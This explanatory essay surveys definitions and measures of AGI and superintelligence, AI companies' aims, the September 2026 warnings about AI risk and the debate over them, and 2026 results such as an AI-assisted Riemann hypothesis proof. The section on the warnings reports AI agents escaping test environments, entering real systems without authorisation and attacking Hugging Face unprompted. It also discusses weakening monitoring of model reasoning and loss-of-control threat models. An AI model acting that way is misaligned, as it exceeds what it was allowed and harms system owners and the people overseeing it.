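# Could AI match and surpass human intelligence, and what would that do to society?

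## What would it mean for a machine to match or exceed human intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical form of AI that would match human ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Several companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say they are working towards one or both. Whether they can succeed, and how success would affect work, politics and safety, are heavily disputed.

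Disagreement about when AGI will arrive is partly about what the term means. One person may expect it in two years and another in fifty because they have different machines in mind. Definitions differ on which human abilities count, which humans set the standard, and whether to test for mental abilities or the ability to do jobs.

### Models and agents

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Training uses an enormous collection of writing and computer code. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the network's prediction with the text that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Grammar, facts and patterns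 of argument all help with prediction, so over many repetitions the network comes to encode a good deal of each.

At this stage the network can only continue documents. Developers then make it useful by training it on sample conversations in which questions receive good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people, other AI models or automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a calculation is correct. This second round of training also produces models that write out their working at length before they answer.

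Most models' weights stop changing once training ends. A model in use can draw on whatever fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, but this doesn't change its weights. Many current systems therefore learn only during training or within the context window, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Developers work around this by saving notes and feeding them back into the window later.

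An AI agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps. The software around the model, often called a harness, supplies a goal and a list of tools, such as a browser or a code editor. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads. This repeats until the agent finishes or its budget runs out. Some agents can also call on other AI systems for help.

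### Where the terms came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud wrote at the University of Maryland in 1997. The paper discusses the arms race that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might set off. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations". They had to be able to do tasks such as running a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to be conscious. When Burnell and colleagues quote his definition, they leave out "industrial or military", which makes it sound more like a theory of the mind than it was.

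Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase, and it was later coined again. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin under the working title "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* Goertzel dates this to about 2002, while the DeepMind paper, which Legg co-wrote, gives 2001. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests try to measure, but conceded that "general" was a problem because every real intelligence handles some kinds of problem better than others. The book's account of AGI emphasized self-understanding, self-control and learning to solve problems that were unknown when the system was built, whereas Gubrud had required only that a system could replace human intelligence.

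The usual meaning of "superintelligence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in his 2014 book of that name applied it to any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. In an earlier short essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) argued that the idea deserved attention because humans dominate the planet through their brains rather than their muscles or teeth, and brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops.

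Bostrom's book describes three forms that superintelligence could take. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023), a set of reading notes, quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated brain. Running at ten thousand times normal speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do about a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

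A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on problems that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do, however long they take, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter guide for an online reading group, adds that each form could eventually build the others, so all three could reach the same results in the long run.

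Readers of that guide disagreed about the collective form. One observed that the world now has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as it had in the eighteenth century, but not a thousand Mozarts, and blamed the way large fields organise themselves. Others replied that earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. Under either explanation, more minds may not produce proportionally more results, and this may also apply to the large teams of AI agents that developers can now run.

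Exceeding humans at one task is much easier than being superintelligent. A pocket calculator, for example, is far better than any human at multiplication but can't do most other things people can. In *Superintelligent*, a reference entry last updated in 2016, Yudkowsky grades a machine's ability within a single domain as subhuman, "par-human" (about as good as most people), weakly superhuman (usually better than anyone), strongly superhuman (better than everyone by a clear margin) or optimal (impossible to improve on). A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every domain. The optimal grade covers games like noughts and crosses, where no amount of intelligence can force a win against a careful player.

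Matching human intelligence may not be far from surpassing it. Gubrud thought a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass it, since the machine would not tire, would have direct access to databases and fast arithmetic, and could be copied without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling.

### Scoring a machine the way psychologists score people

AI researchers have argued about general intelligence in machines largely without reading the psychologists who spent about a century measuring general ability in humans. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls this surprising because the psychological literature offers a definition of general intelligence.

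*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI system with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory the paper uses. To measure AI systems against this definition, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities developed from factor analysis. In factor analysis, researchers give people many different tests and look for scores that rise and fall together, on the assumption that such tests draw on a shared ability.

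*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a hierarchy of human abilities, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than eighty narrow ones at the bottom. One standard list has sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out the physical ones and use ten abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". They then graded two OpenAI models.

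| Ability (each out of 10%) | What the tests ask for | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information | 2 | 4 |
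| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's overall score of 57% combines very uneven results, so it doesn't mean that the model is a little over halfway to a human mind. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and nearly full marks in general knowledge. It scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 had two years earlier, on tests that most people pass without trying, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday or the plot of a film they saw last weekend. Memory retrieval and speed did not improve either,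 so the thirty-point gain over GPT-4 came entirely from the other seven abilities. Both models scored 4 out of 10 for retrieval, with four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements.

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the ten scores, which assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, though they do not really believe this. They compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would in effect have amnesia. Multiplying the scores would fit this comparison better, and would give GPT-5 a zero. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

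Hendrycks and colleagues call an AI system's abilities "jagged" when they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Engineering can make the weaknesses hard to see. A very large context window lets a model consult a long record of earlier work, which looks like memory until the task stretches over weeks, and a search engine can compensate for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality.

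The 57% score is out of date as a description of current AI. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times, but in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still gave scores for only those two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 table in November. A new score would also depend somewhat on who did the grading, because the definition is a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed exam. This lets graders switch to fresh questions when a company has trained its model on the old ones. A score of 100% would require mastery of everything on the list, which is more than a university degree guarantees.

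### Placing a machine among people

Nobody in that exercise gave the same tests to a population of humans. Burnell and colleagues regard the lack of a solid human comparison as a general weakness of earlier work, and their March 2026 framework starts from that problem. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these building blocks.

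Under the paper's protocol, a system takes a wide range of unpublished tests, so that it cannot have trained on the answers, and an independent party checks the results. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education takes the same tests with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the evaluators then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The paper contains only hypothetical profiles, with no results for real systems, and reports large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

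Two of those hypothetical profiles could both pass for "human-level", but they describe very different levels of ability. Suppose the sample has 1,000 people. A system just above the median on every faculty would beat about 500 of them at each one. That ordinary competence would serve well in many real situations, though hundreds of people could still do better at any given faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would beat about 990 people at each one, leaving only about 10 who could do better.

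The median profile does not describe a typical person, because most people fall below the median in at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them (one half multiplied by itself ten times). Human abilities tend to go together, so the true share must be higher, but still well below half. A sample of 1,000 people might include no one at the 99th percentile in all ten. A machine that reached that level would be more evenly gifted than anyone in the sample but could still fall short of superintelligence, because 1,000 ordinary adults are unlikely to include a great mathematician or a leading surgeon. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability, and they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from such a result.

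Burnell and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about whether to test a model with its tools. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that looking up a fact hides a defect in the model's memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose its inner workings and because people will use it in that form. They admit that this makes a model seem more intelligent when somebody improves its harness. A history test also stops measuring memory once the system can search the internet. Testing without tools is better for finding what a model lacks, but tools should be included when the aim is to predict how it will affect an office.

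### Definitions that look at work

Other definitions are based on economic output rather than mental ability. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a cruder definition of AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

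A system could meet an ability-based definition without meeting an economic one, or the reverse. For example, it could score 100% on the ten abilities and still be unable to mend a roof. Conversely, a system with no long-term memory could take over a great deal of paid work if firms reorganised the work around its weaknesses. Economic definitions track what most people worry about, but they also depend on factors outside the machine, including wages, regulation and firms' willingness to change.

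Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks through the same computer interfaces as a remote employee, and runs as millions of copies at ten times human speed or more. This description combines elements of all three of Bostrom's forms. It requires far more ability than a well-educated adult has, but only in "most" fields, so a system with uneven abilities could still qualify.

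### Does "human level" mean anything?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" fails as a definition because people differ enormously in ability, education, culture and access to tools. There is also no agreed list of tasks for comparing them, no agreed way to combine the results and no fixed allowance of time or computing power. Majumdar also argues that human intelligence is not general, since people are adapted to a narrow range of circumstances and fail at large sums that any computer can do easily.

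Majumdar's alternative is to make every claim of generality relative to a stated set of conditions. In his notation, the generality of an agent *A* is

G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

Here τ is a task, μ is the distribution of tasks (how often each kind turns up), B is the budget of time, computing power and other resources, and Π measures how well the agent performs. The formula averages performance over tasks, so the same agent gets a different score with a different μ. He writes that claims of AGI that leave these things unstated are "not false but undefined".

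GPT-5's overall score depends heavily on how its abilities are weighted. Weighting all ten equally gives 57%. If memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, the score would fall to about 32%. Someone who cared only about mathematics and writing could report 100%, while someone who cared only about memory storage could report zero. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that their weights are one choice among many.

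This objection seems right about a single number, but it is much weaker against a profile of separate abilities. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so its overall score is at least as high however the abilities are weighted. The zero for memory storage doesn't depend on the weighting either. Reporting a percentile against a named sample also partly answers the complaint about which humans to use, because readers can see who was in the sample.

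Fixing the list of abilities beforehand also helps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, credits the ten-ability approach with preventing a system from qualifying as general by excelling only on a favourable subset. The paper also identifies two gaps. Covering many domains does not show that a system can cope with conditions unlike anything in its training, and the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

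A profile also makes it easier to see that some consequences could come before AGI by any definition, because an AI could be strategically important without a perfect score in music or visual puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of strategically important AI that might appear earlier or later than a machine with the abilities of an educated adult, including AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, AI that can run cyber campaigns against power grids, and AI that can do AI research without human help.

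## Are companies trying to build such machines, and should their warnings be believed?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are fairly open about what they are trying to build, and OpenAI has been the most specific. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), sets out three priorities for the company. The most urgent is to build an automated AI researcher, which would also help with alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the aims its makers and users intend. The other two are to spread the benefits of scientific progress and economic growth, and to give everyone "a personal AGI".

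OpenAI also steers its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI researches how to build better AI, which then does that research better. Pachocki believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it tried, but automating AI and alignment research seems more pressing to him.

Anthropic's account of its purpose is more conflicted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He thinks refusing to build it would deprive people of those benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic has therefore tried both to succeed commercially and to get AI companies to compete on safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He still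 describes the machine itself most fully in his 2024 essay, where he calls it "powerful AI".

Google DeepMind's interest in AGI is equally plain from the framework its researchers published for measuring progress towards it.

Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing gives an idea of the scale of the effort. The company reported $17 billion in third-quarter revenue and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. Those commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate of $68 billion a year, so they make sense only if the company expects to grow a great deal.

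Spending on this scale shows that Anthropic is serious, but not that superintelligence is within reach, because the same data centres can run existing models for paying customers. Olson (2026), a technology columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, argues in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that much of the money still to be made from AI would come from using the technology of the last two years. She adds that many businesses prefer smaller and cheaper models. OpenAI cut the price of one of its small models by 80% in July 2026 as corporate customers looked more closely at their bills.

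### The warnings of September 2026

AI companies have warned about their own technology for years. The warnings became much louder in September 2026, after a summer of security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without authorisation, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published in Fortune. In the most serious case, a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to.

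In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed", because training repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times and nobody can fully describe how the resulting system behaves. OpenAI's main safety check has been to read the reasoning its models write out before they answer, and Pachocki reports that the company can rely on this less and less. He concludes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed "for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

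Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is that people will need much smarter models to defend themselves against dangerous AI. OpenAI intends to build such defences, but he does not think the need for them excuses recklessness.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He had worked in AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI and then for roughly four months at Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

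Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon's argument was narrower than this suggests. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who could see the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making such a decision on their own.

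Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees at AI companies were generally more concerned, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

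People outside the companies also backed the warning, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

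These people made different claims. Coxon reported what AI developers think could happen by about 2030. Hubinger gave odds for a longer period, based on personal judgement rather than a calculation others could check. Christiano described a loss of control, in which people could no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems acting against their interests. This would be catastrophic but might not kill everyone.

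The first prominent rejection came on 10 September from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of fears about unemployment and human extinction. He said the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government were ways to reduce the harms, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Michael was not a neutral observer, because he leads the Pentagon's push to adopt AI faster and had helped lead negotiations with Anthropic that collapsed when the company demanded extra safeguards on military use. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

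On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He uses "pacing" to mean limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up, not halting training or technical progress. He says two developments convinced him that this is necessary. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than the ones involved, could have been catastrophic. He worries that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

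Amodei also explains why he did not support the slowdown that others proposed in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. But he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

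His plan begins with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with access like an employee's, check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, whether or not its competitors did. The rest of the plan depends on others. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

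Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. He also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right", according to *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026). Leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

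On 13 September, President Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for making claims about things that would not happen, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). A day later he added that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

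Garekar explains Trump's position mainly by competition with China. That competition is a reason to want the United States to lead, but it doesn't show that the technology is safe. Someone could accept everything Coxon said and still prefer that an American company take the risk. Trump separately claims that the feared events won't happen, but he seems to have offered little evidence for this.

### Four suspicions about the companies' motives

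Trump's allies called the warnings both self-serving and overblown. Many critics of the AI industry who disagree with Trump about most other things think the same. They suspect the companies of at least four different motives, and evidence against one motive may not count against the others.

Some critics suspect that the warnings are advertising, since a model said to be clever enough to threaten humanity also sounds clever enough to do a company's office work. Others see the warnings as a distraction because newspapers write less about plagiarism or the water that data centres use when they are writing about extinction.

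Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. If governments decide that AI is too dangerous for most people to build, they may leave it to a few large companies with good political connections. Safety rules can have a similar effect, since a company with billions in revenue can pay for audits that a small competitor couldn't afford.

The remaining suspicion is that the leading companies want to keep their lead, as France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, has alleged. A rule that slows every company equally helps whoever is ahead when it takes effect, because it makes catching up harder, even if it doesn't shut rivals out of the market the way regulatory capture would.

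Alexander (2026), who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the first three of these in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls them "clearly false", and gives three replies.

His first point is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, also turned to campaigning in 2023. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

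Some people risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, and that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He also denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt".

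This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger. But not everyone Alexander counts as an outsider formed their views independently. Christiano, for instance, wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, and in 2017 the two made up OpenAI's entire safety team. People who have worked together and read the same things tend to share mistakes. The survey is better evidence on this point because it covers a much wider group. However, a 10% chance of "extinction or disempowerment" is a weaker claim than a 10% chance of extinction, and almost half of the researchers put even the broader risk below 10%.

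Alexander's second reply is that company leaders were worried long before they had companies. In October 2013 Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. He had no job in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. On a podcast in 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he talked about the danger of an arms race and said he hoped that organisations building AI could learn to cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO.

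Amodei's 2026 proposal clearly derives from these ideas, so he can't have invented it to help sell Anthropic's shares. The same history is less flattering to others in the industry. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei's record shows only what he believes, so each of the other leaders needs to be judged separately.

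The third reply is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Events in September give this some support. Within a day of Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, which a company hoping to build superintelligence would not want. A business that tells the public its product may kill them also invites lawsuits and frightens investors.

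Companies might pursue a scheme even if it is foolish, however, and calling for regulation carries little risk for them when the president has no intention of providing it. They can also benefit without planning anything. A departing researcher's sincere warning may persuade a customer that Anthropic's models are powerful, even if the researcher didn't want that.

Much of the industry has lobbied against regulation, which also counts against the suspicion of regulatory capture. Fortune (2026) reported in May that technology billionaires had convinced Trump to back off an executive order on AI. If the companies were conspiring to get themselves regulated, some of the most influential people in the business were not involved. The suspicion could still apply to a single company that wants a particular rule, and Amodei does want governments to require the other leading companies to match a commitment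 that Anthropic has already made.

Alexander's replies are weakest against the charge that the leaders want to protect their lead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He presumably means this to reassure American readers, but a French minister could fairly take it as confirming the charge. Altman's agreement is some evidence against the idea that pacing is a plan to help Anthropic in particular, since OpenAI is its closest rival. But it doesn't answer the complaint that a handful of American companies would all benefit from pacing, which could be true even if the danger is real.

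### If they mean it, are they right?

Most of Alexander's evidence is about sincerity. Andrew Sharp, a writer who follows the technology industry as a relative outsider, accepts that AI leaders are sincere but thinks they are wrong. In *Some of All Fears* (2026), he describes them as clever ideologues who live in an echo chamber and have little experience outside it. He doesn't think they deserve deference as scientific authorities, and he sees the agreement of so many insiders as a symptom of the problem.

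Sharp's best evidence is the record of past alarms. In 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought that GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, was too dangerous to release. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs and push unemployment to 20%. Sharp also thinks the doom scenarios assume that people will be powerless to respond, even though banks keep offline backups and launching a nuclear weapon takes several people.

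The GPT-2 episode should lower anyone's confidence in such warnings at least a little. Amodei himself now says that even the models of 2023 were too weak for significant deception or cyberattacks. But a false alarm about one model is weak evidence about a much more capable successor, and by September 2026 real break-ins had occurred. Sharp and Amodei agree that the Hugging Face attack did very limited damage, but Amodei worries about the next attack.

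Sharp also complains that the fears are vague and impossible to disprove. This is fair for a statement such as Hubinger's, because humanity could survive until 2036 whether the odds were 10% or 50%. It is less fair to Amodei's prediction about a botnet, which will be wrong if agents are nowhere near able to seize large parts of the internet by September 2027.

Olson also doubts the leaders, but because their conduct doesn't match their words. In television interviews after his essay appeared, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon. If he really did, Olson argues, he would stop Anthropic's research into AI that can build its own successors. Leading biologists did something similar in 1974, when they called a voluntary moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments because of possible hazards. Olson thinks Anthropic could remain extremely valuable by helping customers use the models it already has.

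The companies usually answer that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because the most careful developer would drop out and the less careful ones would carry on. Coxon heard this reasoning from colleagues and decided he could no longer work under it. Hubinger evidently accepts it. The position is coherent and explains how someone could believe in a 10% chance of extinction and still go to work at an AI company. But it would also suit a company that cared only about money, so outsiders can infer very little about what a company's leaders believe from their decision to keep building.

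A company's warnings would be easier to believe if it gave something up to act on them. Anthropic has promised to admit evaluators, who may be useful, but they don't slow the company down by themselves, and Amodei leaves limits on speed to agreements that others would have to join. Altman's decision to postpone selling shares could cost more, although companies postpone share sales for many reasons.

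### Whether sincere leaders should regulate themselves

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, thinks their sincerity is beside the point. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, though he does not extend this to Altman or Musk. But he thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern. He describes Amodei as "not worried enough to delay going public" at a time when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

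Karpf's main objection would apply even to a leader with no such ambitions. He thinks no industry should design its own regulation, because commercial pressure distorts good intentions in predictable ways. His main example is the plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by a company don't have that power behind them.

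Karpf then asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and competitors offer top engineers far more. If the evaluators earn similar salaries, the money will have to come from people heavily invested in the company. If they earn a fifth as much while doing similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001.

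This criticism seems the most durable because it doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives. The problem it identifies is also easier to fix than bad faith would be. Amodei wants governments to make evaluators compulsory at other leading companies, and Pachocki suggests that government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety standards. A law that gave evaluators public funding, a right of access and the power to publish would meet much of Karpf's objection, and Anthropic would find it hard to oppose without embarrassment. Karpf would still want people outside the industry to write that law. He also wants regulators to use the powers they already have, and he cites Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

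### What the public believes

Most Americans were uneasy about AI well before Coxon resigned. Fortune reported in May 2026 that repeated polls had found that a majority, including a majority of Republicans, feared its effect on jobs and its possible harm to education and children's mental health. Many people also opposed data centres near their homes. When Trump dismissed the September warnings, he therefore disagreed with many of his own voters about whether AI is something to worry about.

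Those polls were about jobs, schools and children. People can worry about all three without expecting AI to kill anyone, so the polls are not evidence that the public shares Hubinger's fears. They do suggest that if companies hoped talk of extinction would distract people from more ordinary harms, it had not worked by the spring of 2026.

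## How close to human ability are the systems of 2026?

The companies' warnings and sales pitches both depend on what AI can already do, and tests of its abilities give very different impressions. In late 2026 AI models settled two of the most famous open problems in mathematics. At about the same time, six of the best models tried the everyday work of a small research organisation, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its staff.

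### Research mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the prime numbers. Primes are irregularly spaced, but a standard formula estimates how many there are below any number *x*. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error grows no faster than roughly √*x* times the logarithm of *x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 1.1 million.

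Alpöge began the search in an easier mathematical setting and steered it towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). So the AI did much of the work, but in a direction that a professional mathematician chose.

Few people expected the proof so soon. In August, about three months before it arrived, an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but found a related result. Anthropic reported that Claude offered to write the result up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

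Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, but no conventional paper. A small program at the core of Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the AI or even understand the argument. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the file correctly states the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that more than 175,000 modules of the code passed formal checks, including checks by two independent verifiers. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, endorsed the proof the day after its release.

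TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) rightly called the original version of the AI proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis unreadable to humans. Five days later, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the shorter version also passed outside checks.

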